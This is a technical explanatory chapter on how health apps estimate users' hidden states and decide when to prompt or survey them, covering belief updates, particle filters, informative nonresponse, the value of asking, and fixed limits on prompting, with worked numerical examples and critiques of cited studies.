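The software sees only the signals and its own actions. From these it computes b(s), its belief in each state s. After action a and new signal o, the updated belief is

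b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum predicts where the user has moved, and the first factor corrects the prediction with the new signal. Gao and colleagues explain why this is useful: the belief summarizes the whole history, so the best policy needs nothing else. That holds only if the probabilities in the model are right.

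### A receptive or worn-out user

Suppose Nadia is either receptive or worn out at 12:30, and the software estimates a 0.6 probability that she is receptive. A prompt is worth +1 if she is receptive and −1 if she is worn out, and silence is worth 0. Sending is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the software should send the prompt.

The system then checks whether she has opened the app this morning and finds that she has not. She opens it in the morning with probability 0.7 when she is receptive and 0.3 when she is worn out.

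1. The probability that she is receptive and leaves the app closed is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
2. The probability that she is worn out and leaves it closed is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
3. The new belief that she is receptive is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39.
4. Sending is now worth 0.39 − 0.61 = −0.22, so the software should stay silent.

If she had opened the app, the belief would have risen to 0.78 and sending would have been worth 0.56. She opens it 54 percent of the time, so a policy that uses this signal earns 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.30 per decision on average, compared with 0.20 for one that ignores it and always sends.

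Nadia's state can also change overnight. If she stays receptive with probability 0.8 and recovers from being worn out with probability 0.3, the system's estimate of the probability that she is receptive moves from 0.39 to 0.39 × 0.8 + 0.61 × 0.3 ≈ 0.50 by morning. Without new signals, it gradually returns to 0.6.

Many systems discard the probabilities and give the policy only the likeliest state. With the payoffs above, this doesn't change the immediate decision, because sending is worthwhile whenever "receptive" is the likelier label. But if prompting a worn-out Nadia is worth −2, because she might delete the app, then sending at a belief of 0.6 is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The policy sends anyway, because the label is still "receptive". Sending is now worthwhile only when the belief exceeds 2/3, but a policy that receives only labels acts the same at 0.6 as at 0.99. If the next update starts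 from the label, the software also loses the information about how weak the earlier evidence was.

### What inference errors cost in simulation

*Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this problem, simulated users of a walking app. Each user had a context, stressed or not stressed, that changed at random over up to 50 decision points. The policy could send nothing, a generic message that added 50 steps, or a message tailored to one of the two contexts. A tailored message added 200 steps if it matched the user's context and none if it didn't.

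Every message increased habituation, which reduced later gains. A wrongly tailored message also added 0.4 to the user's disengagement risk. The user quit when the risk reached 1, so three such mistakes in quick succession ended the episode.

The team varied the context inference error, the share of moments at which the most likely label is wrong, from 10 to 41 percent. They compared policies that received the true context, the most likely label or the probability of each label, with habituation and disengagement risk either visible or hidden. They also compared two learning algorithms, DQN and REINFORCE. DQN estimates the long-run value of each action in each observed state. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, runs whole episodes and then makes the actions that preceded high total rewards more likely.

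With perfect information, DQN earned a total reward of about 3,000 steps per episode. With likeliest labels that were wrong 40 percent of the time, both algorithms lost about half their reward. Probabilities recovered some of the loss:

| Wrong labels | Steps gained by using probabilities, DQN | Steps gained by using probabilities, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 483 | 282 |
| 17% | 763 | 515 |
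| 27% | 518 | 220 |
| 31% | 320 | 99 |
| 41% | 51 (not significant) | −26 (not significant) |

The gain came largely from sending no message when the context was unclear, which REINFORCE mostly did at 17 percent error when given probabilities. When given labels, it sent tailored messages more often at those moments, and more users quit. At 41 percent error the advantage disappeared, probably because most of the probabilities were then close to 0.5 and gave little more information than the label.

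Hiding habituation and disengagement risk cut DQN's reward from about 3,000 to 1,500, even with the true context, but reduced REINFORCE's only slightly. DQN builds its estimate for one moment from its estimate for the next, so it goes wrong when a fresh user and one close to disengaging look identical. REINFORCE uses the total reward that followed, so it does not need the observed state to be complete.

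That robustness required 15,000 training episodes, or up to 750,000 decisions, while an ADAPT participant supplies at most 432 decisions. Karine and colleagues therefore present their results as upper bounds. The simulated users also shared the same habituation and disengagement settings, so the same pattern of messages suited all of them. The result is better evidence for training a policy gradient method in a simulator than for letting it learn from one real person.

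### Errors that distort learning

Inference errors also affect what an algorithm learns about prompts. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, use the example of Sense2Stop, a trial in which software estimated each participant's stress from sensor data every minute after they tried to quit smoking. When a regression uses noisy readings, it underestimates how much the true quantity matters, an effect known as attenuation. In the simplest case, the slope shrinks by the factor

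variance of true stress / (variance of true stress + variance of the error).

If the two variances are equal, the algorithm learns half the true slope, and more data do not help.

Statisticians normally correct for measurement error by subtracting its known variance. That correction fails in a bandit because the software uses the same faulty readings to decide when to prompt. If it prompts when stress looks low, the prompted moments include too many readings that were low by chance. Guo and colleagues therefore also weight each moment using the recorded probability of the action taken, and prove that their algorithm's average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

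The method assumes that errors average to zero and that their size is known, for instance from a pilot study. A detector that always mistakes one user's coffee for stress breaks the first assumption. Even an algorithm that has learned the effects correctly will make a bad decision when the current reading is wrong.

### Language models that read users' descriptions

A step counter cannot detect that Nadia has sprained her ankle, but she could easily say so. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) presents a system that lets users describe their state in free text. A Thompson sampling bandit proposes a message, then a language model reads the latest description and either allows or blocks the message. The language model cannot choose a message, so designers keep control of the content.

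The test used simulated users who were sometimes unable to walk, which the bandit could not observe. ChatGPT wrote 1,000 descriptions for them, such as "I twisted my ankle" and "I feel energized". The largest of three language models judged correctly whether to send a message in 99.9 percent of cases, and the smaller two in 88 and 92 percent. Most of the smaller models' mistakes were blocking messages unnecessarily. The filter clearly increased users' total step count when they had a 30 percent chance of losing the ability to walk at each time step, but it made little difference when the chance was 5 percent.

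The most accurate model did not produce the most steps. Karine and Marlin suggest that the bandit sends too many messages because it does not account for habituation, so blocking some of them by mistake gave users a rest. A rise in reward is therefore poor evidence that a system has estimated its users' states accurately.

The main difficulty is probably user reporting rather than model accuracy, since the models date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger. The simulation was generous in having every user send a description as soon as they lost the ability to walk and another as soon as they recovered. A real user may never mention an injured ankle. One who does may forget to report that it has healed, and the filter could then block messages for months. Karine and Marlin also warn that people may be least likely to respond around major life events.

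### ADAPT's particle filter, step by step

Every Sunday, ADAPT's survey uses either the full 12-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7, or only three questions, and some participants will not answer. Liu and colleagues therefore have the software maintain a belief about each participant's full score and update it on Monday night with a **particle filter**. The filter represents the belief as a large set of weighted guesses, called particles, each of which is one possible history of the participant's weekly scores.

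1. For each particle, the software draws new coefficients for the equations that link scores, steps and expected feelings about activity. Gao and colleagues explain that a filter that draws them only once tries out different values only at the start, and the estimates then degenerate.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by how probable the past week's data are under that particle. A particle with a high score for last week loses weight if the participant then walked little and expected to dislike activity. New data can therefore correct an old guess.
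3. It adds a score for the new week. After a full survey, every particle takes the reported score, and its weight depends on how well it had predicted that score. After a short survey, each particle combines its prediction with the three answers. After no survey, it draws a score from its prediction alone.
4. It computes the effective number of particles, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If this is below half the actual number, the software redraws the set in proportion to the weights, which copies heavy particles and drops light ones, and makes all weights equal.
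5. It passes the weighted mean and standard deviation to the policy as part of the state. The mean also serves as the week's score in the reward.

Suppose an invented participant, Ruth, is tracked with only four particles, which have equal weights and scores for last week of 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0. Ruth walked little, and step 2 changes the weights to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. She skips the Sunday survey, so the software draws a new score for each particle from that particle's prediction, giving 3.6, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.9. The effective number of particles is 1/(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 3.3, which is above 2, so the software does not resample. The new belief has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If Ruth had completed the full survey with a score of 3.8, all four particles would have moved to 3.8 and the standard deviation would have been zero.

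The method handles uncertainty well, but in a week without a survey, the reward comes from the model's prediction, which depends partly on steps. A policy that got Ruth walking more while she enjoyed it less could keep receiving a good reward until she answered another survey. Her daily ratings of how she expects activity to feel would limit this error, but only if she kept completing them.

### What silence means

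ADAPT's designers treat an unanswered survey as a sign of burden. They assume that the chance of an answer depends on how useful the participant finds the app. They also assume that, once the software has accounted for perceived usefulness and the participant's history, a missing answer gives no further information about how the participant feels about activity. Liu and colleagues call this a working assumption.

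The software estimates perceived usefulness each week with a fixed formula:

This week's estimate of the user's unobserved state is 0.915 + 0.119 × last week's estimate + 0.318 × page views + 0.232 × wristband wear + 0.905 × share of daily check-ins completed.

Two other inputs, whether the participant completed the weekly survey and how they rated the app in it, have zero weight. Missing one Sunday survey therefore does not directly lower the estimate, but missing daily check-ins lowers it a lot. A participant who rates the app 1 out of 7 gets the same estimate as one who rates it 7 if their other data match.

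Liu and colleagues explain the zero weights by saying the daily signals already contain the information. However, they allowed only zero or positive weights, so a missed check-in could never count in the app's favour. They also fitted the formula to estimates from a larger model that already links answering to perceived usefulness. The weights therefore cannot be used to confirm that users who don't answer feel burdened.

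If Ruth has flu and misses a whole week of check-ins, her estimated usefulness drops by 0.905. Through the early-warning term in ADAPT's reward, this lowers the reward for that week's suggestions by 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.81. When she recovers, the reward for the next week's suggestions rises by about the same amount. The suggestions cause neither change. Because the software sends suggestions partly at random, such errors should tend to cancel out over many illnesses, but Ruth's policy has only 36 weeks to learn from.

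Silence has other causes too. *Presenting and Evaluating a Smartwatch-Based Intervention for Smoking Relapse (StopWatch)*, a two-week study with 18 smokers, reports battery problems that affected how people used the system. These causes call for different responses, but the data may not show which one applies. The patterns below are plausible guesses, not findings.

| Cause of silence | What the other data might show | Sensible response |
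|---|---|---|
| Burden | App use and check-ins fade over weeks while steps continue | Fewer prompts |
| Illness | Steps fall suddenly | No activity prompts until recovery |
| Personal crisis | Possibly the same as burden or illness | Contact from a person |
| Travel | Steps continue at unusual hours | New prompt times |
| Flat battery | Data from the device stop all at once | A reminder to charge, and no change to the belief |

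A model that leaves out a cause gives it a probability of zero. In the two-state example, if Nadia's state stays the same, three days with a closed app reduce the probability that she is receptive from 0.6 to 0.11 and raise the probability that she is "worn out" to 0.89. Suppose the model also included a third state, "ill or in crisis", with a starting probability of 0.10 and a 95 percent chance of a closed app each day, and the other two states started at 0.55 and 0.35. After the same three days, the probability that she is ill or in crisis would be 0.39, but the two-state policy would leave her alone.

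Unanswered surveys can also keep bad weeks out of the reward. Statisticians call missing data informative when the chance of an answer depends on what the answer would have been. Suppose Ruth's true score is 5 in half of all weeks and 3 in the other half, and she answers 90 percent of surveys in good weeks but 40 percent in bad ones. Her answers average 4.4, although her true average is 4.0. In the weeks she doesn't answer, her true average is 3.3. If perceived usefulness and her other data do not reveal the difference, ADAPT's filter will overestimate her score in those weeks.

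The data behind ADAPT's models provide only a limited test of the assumption. They come from people who completed 12 weeks of an earlier trial, which excludes anyone who dropped out. The team also removed five participants who had answered no weekly surveys or no daily surveys. These exclusions are reasonable for fitting a model, but they remove the people whose nonresponse most needed explaining.

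A better test would use the earlier trial's randomization. Some weeks had more suggestions than others by chance, and if burden keeps people from answering surveys, they should leave more surveys unanswered after the weeks with more suggestions. Researchers could also ask returning participants why they had stopped answering. Pulick and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that no daily check-in is missing.

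### How a wrong estimate would show

The most direct check of the belief compares the score the filter predicts before Ruth's next full survey with her actual score. About 95 percent of scores should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction, and the errors should average zero. If scores after a silent week are regularly lower than predicted, silence contained information about her feelings and ADAPT's assumption is wrong. This check can miss a bad spell that ended before she resumed answering.

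Prediction errors should also show no pattern over time. Liu and colleagues found one in their simulation model's errors for weekly scores, and that model resembles the one in the filter. Errors in consecutive weeks were negatively correlated for all 21 participants with enough data, from −0.02 to −0.73, so when a score was above the prediction one week, it tended to be below the prediction the next. Short series produce some negative correlation by themselves, but the consistency across participants suggests that the model carries too much of one week's score into the next prediction. The team reproduced the pattern in the simulator, but the filter treats successive errors as unrelated.

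Matching average rates is a weaker check. The same models reproduced each participant's rate of daily check-ins to within 0.018, but were less accurate for weekly survey completion, mainly for participants with few or nearly identical outcomes. A good match shows that the model predicts how often people go silent, but not why, because a model in which illness causes the silence could match the same rates.

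For prompting decisions, the most relevant test is whether the belief predicts the effect of a prompt. Because the software randomizes prompts, analysts can compare prompted and unprompted moments separately for high and low belief that the user was receptive. If prompts work equally well in both groups, the estimated state is wrong or does not matter for the decision. NeCamp and colleagues made this kind of comparison using reported mood instead of an estimated state, and found that the effect of notifications changed sign. Sensors can worsen after release, so a belief that passes this test in a trial may need testing again.

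All these checks need data from the user. If Ruth stops answering and takes off the wristband, the filter still produces a mean every Monday, with a standard deviation that reflects only the causes of uncertainty its model includes. A well-timed question could help while she is still willing to answer.

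## Deciding when to survey the user

Every survey takes Ruth some effort, and too many may make her stop answering, so a system should weigh what an answer would add against the burden of asking. Psychologists have measured this burden in many studies, but the evidence on when an answer justifies it comes mainly from mathematics and simulation.

### What surveys cost

In ecological momentary assessment, researchers send people short surveys during their everyday lives, often several times a day. The clearest evidence on burden comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to more or fewer surveys, or to longer or shorter ones. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) reports two such experiments with students. It also reviews earlier ones, including a trial with pain patients by Stone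 and colleagues and a student experiment, *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, by Eisele, Vachon and colleagues.

| Experiment | Comparison | Burden people reported | Share of surveys answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasselhorn and colleagues, 313 students | 3 or 9 surveys a day, 7 days | Higher with 9 | No effect |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues, 282 students | 33 or 82 questions per survey, 14 days | No effect | No effect |
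| Eisele and colleagues, frequency | 3, 6 or 9 surveys a day, 14 days | No effect | No effect |
| Eisele and colleagues, length | 30 or 60 questions per survey, 14 days | Higher with 60 | Lower with 60 |
| Stone and colleagues, pain patients | 3, 6 or 12 surveys a day, 14 days | Higher with more | No effect |

The experiments had conflicting results on whether frequency or length causes the burden, but in all of them, asking more often did not reduce the response rate, the share of surveys that people answered. People can evidently feel more burdened and still keep answering, at least for a week or two. ADAPT estimates how useful participants find the app largely from the daily check-ins they complete, so its estimate could stay high while participants grow tired of the surveys.

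Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, mostly find no effect of survey frequency on response rates. *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research* describes one that covered 477 articles and found no link between the number of surveys and the response rate. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* found no such link in 23 studies with 1 to 10 surveys a day. However, a meta-analysis of mental health research by Vachon and colleagues found lower response rates in studies with more surveys a day.

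Comparisons between studies can hide an effect, because studies that ask more often tend to be shorter. In *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment*, the correlation between surveys per day and study length in days was −0.40. Researchers also sometimes exclude people who rarely answer, which raises the reported response rate. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* found average response rates of 91 percent in studies with one survey a day and 77 percent in studies with several, but 13 of its 48 studies had dropped participants from the analysis.

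An answer is of little use if the person taps through the survey without reading it. Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, reanalysed Eisele and colleagues' experiment and used the time people spent on each screen to identify careless answers. More frequent surveys led to more careless answers and made carelessness rise faster from day to day. Longer surveys had no such effect. *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies on participant burden*, a dissertation that used Hasselhorn and colleagues' data, found that frequency did not affect carelessness. The results may differ because the dissertation's data covered one week instead of two, which would have made an effect that builds up over days harder to see, or because the two analyses used different methods.

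Longer surveys may also make answers less accurate. The students who answered 82 questions at a time reported moods that varied less than those of students who answered 33. If both groups' real moods varied equally, a system relying on the longer survey would be more likely to miss a bad week.

The experiments were also much shorter than most health programmes. Howard and Lamb (2023), in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, sent 196 students 182 surveys, and the response rate fell gradually from 88.9 to 70 percent. Surprise bonuses made no difference, and students answered fewer surveys in the week after winning a gift card. No group received fewer surveys, so the study cannot show whether asking less often would have slowed the decline.

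Study participants are often paid, which is another reason not to expect similar response rates in an ordinary app. In *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm*, 83.5 percent of studies paid participants, and response rates still ranged from 38 to 92 percent. *Responsible data selection method for algorithmic personalization of health apps* reports only 17.68 percent adherence to surveys in Grow It!, an app that 2,974 people aged 12 to 25 used for three or six weeks. For an app meant to run for months, the gradual decline and the Grow It! figure are probably better guides than the steady response rates of short experiments.

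### Fixed, random and learned schedules

A fixed schedule, such as ADAPT's Sunday survey, lets people know when to expect a question. Vachon and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that fixed times raise response rates, although the studies it compared may have differed in other ways. Ruth's answers are also easy to compare from week to week because the timing does not depend on how she is doing. But the software asks on Sundays even when it could have predicted her score, and does not ask on a Wednesday when something has just changed.

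A random schedule reaches moments that a fixed one would miss. It also lets researchers measure the burden of a survey by comparing Ruth's app use after days with and without one, much as a micro-randomized trial measures the effect of a prompt. Because ADAPT chooses between its long and short forms at random, its data could show whether people who get the 12-item version are less likely to answer the following week.

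Software can also learn when to survey the user. *Current challenges and opportunities in active and passive data collection* describes systems that use machine learning to find less disruptive moments, select the most relevant questions, or skip a survey when a model can do without the answer. A convenient time to ask may not be when the answer is useful. For example, Nadia may have plenty of time at lunch, when her answer would change nothing, but no time at 18:00, when information about how she feels would be most useful.

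Learned timing makes the answers harder to interpret. If the software asks Ruth mainly in weeks when it expects a low score, her average answer will probably be lower than her true average. Analysts can correct for this as they do in a micro-randomized trial if the policy sometimes asks at random, regardless of what it has learned.

### What an answer is worth

For a single decision, a survey answer has value only if it could change what the software does. In the simple case from earlier, Nadia is either receptive, with probability b, or worn out. A prompt is worth +1 if she is receptive and −1 if she is worn out, and silence is worth 0.

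- Without asking, the software sends a prompt only if b is above 0.5, so the decision is worth max(2b − 1, 0) on average.
- With a truthful answer, it sends a prompt only when she is receptive, so the decision is worth b.

The gain from asking is b − max(2b − 1, 0), which equals min(b, 1 − b). This is the probability that the software's best guess about her is wrong, because each wrong guess loses 1 in this example. When b is 0.6, the gain is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The gain is largest at b = 0.5 and zero when there is no uncertainty, at b = 0 or b = 1.

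An answer can also help on later days. As assumed earlier, Nadia stays receptive overnight with probability 0.8 and recovers from being worn out with probability 0.3. If she reports today that she is receptive, tomorrow's belief is 0.8 and a prompt is worth 0.6. If she reports that she is worn out, tomorrow's belief is 0.3 and the software stays silent. She reports being receptive with probability b = 0.6, so tomorrow's decision is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on average, compared with 0.20 if the software had not asked. The extra value shrinks from 0.16 tomorrow to 0.04 the day after. On the third day the software would send a prompt whatever she had answered, so the old answer no longer helps.

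### A fixed cost for each question

The simplest way to penalize questions is to subtract the same amount, c, from the reward for each one. This is called an action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process, or ACNO-MDP. In this model, asking reveals the user's exact state and has no effect on the user. When the software doesn't ask, it relies on its predictions. The aim is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards minus these penalties.

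Finding the best policy exactly takes a lot of computation because the software has to plan for every belief it might hold. In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) propose a shortcut that separates the two decisions.

1. The software chooses between prompting and silence as if it will know the user's state from the next step onwards. It averages the long-run value Q(s, a) of each action a over the possible states s, weighted by its belief, and takes the action with the highest average.
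2. It predicts the belief b′ that will follow that action.
3. It computes how much better the next decision would be if it knew the new state, and asks if the gain is at least as large as the cost.

In symbols, it asks when

γ · [Σₛ b′(s) maxₐ Q(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ b′(s) Q(s, a)] − c ≥ 0.

The first term in the brackets uses the best action for each state, and the second uses one action for the whole belief. For Nadia, with b′ = 0.6, a daily discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 0.2 for asking and a state that does not depend on prompts, the result is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16. This is positive, so the software surveys her.

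Krale and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this rule can lose. The limit applies to the model they assume, which fits a health app poorly because a survey does more than subtract 0.2 from today's reward. It may make Nadia less interested in the app next week, and the software has to learn how much less.

Learning how a user's state changes also takes many surveys. Rawashdeh (2025), in *Optimizing Algorithms for Mobile Health Interventions with Active Querying Optimization*, explains that Act-Then-Measure surveys the user on the first few visits to each combination of state and action, because it learns how states change only from surveys. A model with 64 states and two actions has 128 combinations. Even one survey for each would take more than four months at one survey a day.

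### Questions that do harm later

Gao and colleagues let a query worsen the user's later states instead of giving it a fixed penalty. They call their ask-then-prompt model an actively observable Markov decision process (AOMDP).

The value of asking has two parts. Write V₀(b) for the best future reward if the software does not ask and has only its belief b. Write V₀(u) for the best future reward if it somehow knows the true state u without having asked, and V₁(u) if it knows u because it asked. Apart from a discount factor that multiplies everything, the value of asking is

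[average of V₀(u) − V₀(b)] + [average of V₁(u) − V₀(u)],

where the averages are over the states the software considers possible.

The first bracket is the immediate effect, which is the benefit of knowing the state. It is never negative, because the software could always ignore the information. Despite its name, it includes any benefit from the answer on later days. The second bracket is the delayed effect. It compares two situations in which the software has the same information but the user received a survey in only one, so the difference is the survey's effect on the user. This effect is negative if surveys are tiring.

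Suppose a survey annoys Nadia enough to make each of her next four prompts worth 0.05 less, a total delayed loss of 0.2. If we count only the benefit to today's decision, the value of asking is as follows.

| Belief that she is receptive | Worth without asking | Worth with an answer | Gain | Gain minus delayed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
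| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Asking is worthwhile only when min(b, 1 − b) is more than 0.2, so the software's belief b that the user is receptive must be between 0.2 and 0.8. The range shifts if surveys annoy some users more than others. If the delayed penalty is 0.1 for a receptive user and 0.5 for a worn-out one, asking is worthwhile when b is between about 0.36 and 0.83. The software would then ask less often when it suspects that the user is worn out.

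A policy like this can stop contacting the user indefinitely, because the software sends neither prompts nor surveys when its belief is below 0.2. In the original example, this lasts at most a day because Nadia has a 0.3 chance of recovering overnight, which raises the belief above 0.2. But if the software wrongly assumed a recovery chance of 0.02, the belief would settle at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2) = 0.09 unless other signals corrected it. The software would then never send the survey that would reveal its mistake. Sending occasional surveys regardless of the belief would prevent this.

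### Testing active asking on simulated users

Gao and colleagues tested their approach on 42 simulated users, each based on a HeartSteps participant. Every day the software could survey the user on how committed they felt to being active, and then send one walking suggestion. Commitment was both the hidden state and the reward. Too many surveys or suggestions reduced the user's engagement, which made suggestions less effective and lowered later commitment.

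The team compared always asking, never asking, active asking (their algorithm, which learns when to ask) and a version of Act-Then-Measure. They ran each one 50 times in every scenario. The scenarios differed in how strongly a suggestion's benefit depended on commitment and how much a survey reduced the next reward. The table shows average standardized effects.

| How much commitment matters to the benefit of a suggestion | No harm from a survey | Harm of 0.010 | Harm of 0.039 |
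|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Always asking won | Never asking won | Never asking won |
| 0.119 | Always asking won | Active asking won | Never asking won |
| 0.191 | Always asking won | Active asking won | Never asking won |

The 2025 version of the paper contradicts itself about which results belong to which level of harm. The table follows the column labels. Under the opposite reading, active asking would win when surveys did more harm and lose when they did less, which makes little sense, especially since the algorithm asked less often as the harm grew.

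When surveys were harmless, always asking earned the most reward because it did not have to learn whether to ask, and active asking earned nearly as much. At the highest level of harm, active asking lost reward early, while it was learning. It later gained reward faster than never asking, so a longer run might have put it ahead. Act-Then-Measure generally did worse, even though the team tried four fixed costs and reported only the best result. The method had to sort continuous quantities into 64 states, which hid small changes in the reward.

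These results support active asking less than the middle column suggests. HeartSteps had not tested the effect of surveys, so the team set the size of their harm by hand. For the lower two rows, the team also raised the importance of commitment by hand above the 0.026 estimated from HeartSteps data. At 0.026, never asking did best whenever surveys did any harm. Active asking may still be worthwhile for states that matter more. In the trial with medical interns, for example, the previous week's mood changed whether notifications helped or hurt.

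Never asking also had advantages in the simulation that a real app might lack. All the algorithms except Act-Then-Measure started with estimates from earlier HeartSteps users, and their equations had the same form as those that generated the simulated users. If the equations were wrong for a real person, the error would be hard to detect without asking about commitment. Even in the simulation, never asking gave much less accurate estimates of how commitment changes than active asking, which was nearly as accurate as always asking. Never asking also lost a lot of reward when the team changed the simulation so that unprompted physical activity gave no information about commitment.

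Gao and colleagues also prove that the option to ask makes learning easier. In a general partially observable problem, the data needed to find a nearly optimal policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With queries that reveal the state, the amount needed grows only polynomially. The proof assumes finitely many states, a fixed number of steps and a reward that the software always observes. It therefore does not cover their HeartSteps simulation, where commitment is continuous and the software observes the reward only through queries. Even polynomial growth can require far more data than the few hundred days one user might supply.

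### Why an algorithm may keep asking

Rawashdeh ran two versions of Act-Then-Measure for 500 days on simulated users based on HeartSteps data. The standard version stores a single estimate of each action's value in each state, and the Bayesian version also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. The standard version gradually reduced its surveys to just under 40% of opportunities, while the Bayesian version continued to survey users at more than 80%. With one opportunity a day, that would be nearly three surveys a week compared with nearly six. Neither version learned a good policy, as both earned only slightly positive rewards with no sustained improvement.

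Rawashdeh attributes the constant asking to a loop.

1. Answers explain only part of what happens next, because engagement changes partly at random and the effects of actions arrive late.
2. The value estimates therefore remain uncertain.
3. The algorithm responds to the uncertainty by asking again.
4. Each survey changes engagement and later rewards, which makes the data harder to interpret.

Neither version can detect the fourth step, because both assume that asking does not affect the user. The third step confuses uncertainty about whether Nadia is receptive today with uncertainty about how much prompts help receptive users. A survey can settle the first, but one more answer does very little to reduce the second, which takes many comparisons of prompted and unprompted moments.

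The equations suggest that the explanation is incomplete. When new data arrive, the Bayesian version moves an estimate towards them by a fraction

K = σ²/(σ² + τ²),

where σ² is the uncertainty of the estimate and τ² is the noise in the data. Rawashdeh writes that K depends inversely on the uncertainty, but the formula gives the opposite: an uncertain estimate takes a larger step. The uncertainty then shrinks to (1 − K)σ², however surprising the data were. With a starting σ² of 1 and a τ² of 0.5, ten updates bring it down to about 0.05. Only rarely visited combinations of state and action should remain uncertain. The formula for the value of asking also uses only the estimates themselves, not their uncertainty.

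A more likely cause is that large steps make the rarely updated estimates fluctuate by chance, which exaggerates the value of asking. To value an answer, an algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate in each state, and that estimate is often too high by chance. Gao and colleagues warn about this effect, known as maximization bias.

Suppose prompts have no effect on Nadia in either state, so her survey answer is worthless. If random errors put the value of a prompt at +0.3 when she is receptive and −0.3 when she is worn out, the apparent gain from asking at b = 0.6 is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If both errors have the same sign, the apparent gain is zero. It is never negative, so the errors do not cancel out. Gao and colleagues reduce this bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it.

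Rawashdeh also tested the algorithms on FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a slippery grid and can check its position for a penalty of 0.05. In the most slippery version, the Bayesian algorithm checked its position an average of 83.87 times per attempt and scored −3.64 after penalties. The standard one checked 4.14 times and scored −0.17. Reaching the goal earns 1, so adding back the penalties implies that the Bayesian algorithm succeeded in about 55 percent of attempts and the standard one in about 4 percent. Checking more often helped the Bayesian algorithm reach the goal, but the penalties were much larger than the reward for reaching it.

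The same could happen in a health app, especially if its reward leaves out survey burden. A query rate that stays high after months of learning is therefore a warning sign, though not proof of a fault, since some users' states do change quickly. Algorithms can also ask too little. Rawashdeh describes an earlier method, AMRL-Q, that always stops asking eventually, even where asking would help.

### Missing and inaccurate answers

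Both models assume that every query gets a complete and truthful reply. Suppose instead that Nadia answers half of her surveys, at random, and that an ignored survey annoys her as much as an answered one. At b = 0.6, the expected gain falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which equals the delayed cost, so asking has no net benefit. Under these assumptions, asking is worthwhile only for beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6.

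With a response rate of 40 percent or less, sending the survey is never worthwhile in this example, because the gain from an answer is at most 0.5. The adherence reported for Grow It! is below 20 percent. If only answered surveys annoyed the user, the expected burden would fall along with the gain, and the original range of 0.2 to 0.8 would still apply. Designers therefore need to know whether the burden comes from the interruption or from the effort of answering, and the student experiments give conflicting results on this.

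In practice, people do not skip surveys at random. Suppose Nadia answers 80 percent of the time when she is receptive and 20 percent when she is worn out. Starting from b = 0.6, silence lowers the probability that she is receptive to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27. Software that takes this into account sends no prompt after silence and gains 0.28 from asking. Software that treats silence as uninformative sends the prompt anyway and gains only 0.08. If asking also causes a delayed loss of 0.2, it is worthwhile only for the first system. That system, however, needs response rates for each state.

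Losing users distorts averages in a similar way. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60 percent of users are satisfied, but unsatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to come back than satisfied users. A survey of the active users then measures 68 percent satisfaction. A health app that learns from everyone's answers could overestimate how welcome its prompts are, because the people who disliked them have left.

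Wrong answers also reduce the value of asking. If Nadia always replies but is right about her state only 80 percent of the time, the gain at b = 0.6 is again 0.2, no more than the delayed cost. When she reports being receptive, the correct belief is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86. An AOMDP would treat her answer as certain, as ADAPT's filter does with a full questionnaire. If frequent surveys make people more careless, as Ulitzsch and colleagues found, the beliefs of an algorithm that asks often would become more certain while the answers became less accurate.

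The AOMDP also does not allow for partial answers, because its queries reveal either the whole hidden state or nothing. ADAPT's filter can use a partial answer.

Questions that screen for a crisis should follow a fixed schedule that the learned policy cannot change, because the estimated value of an answer can be wrong in many ways.

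## Setting fixed limits, fallbacks and monitoring

Designers should not let the policy control crisis questions, how many prompts and queries a user can receive, the hours when they can arrive, whether they can arrive during driving or other moments when a prompt could cause an accident, or the user's choice to turn everything off. Designers can write a fixed rule for each of these before launch and let the policy choose only among the actions that the rules allow.

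### Rules the policy cannot change

A **cap** limits how many prompts or queries the software can send in a day or a week. Suppose Nadia's app can send her five prompts a week, and its policy has no information about the cap and prompts her with probability 0.6 at each of her two daily decision points. If the week starts on Monday, there is an 83 percent chance that the app will have sent all five by Friday night. In that case, she gets no prompts at the weekend, even if that is when they help her most. Replacing the weekly cap with a daily cap of one would spread the prompts out. Adding the number of remaining prompts to the state would also spread them out, because the policy could then learn to save some.

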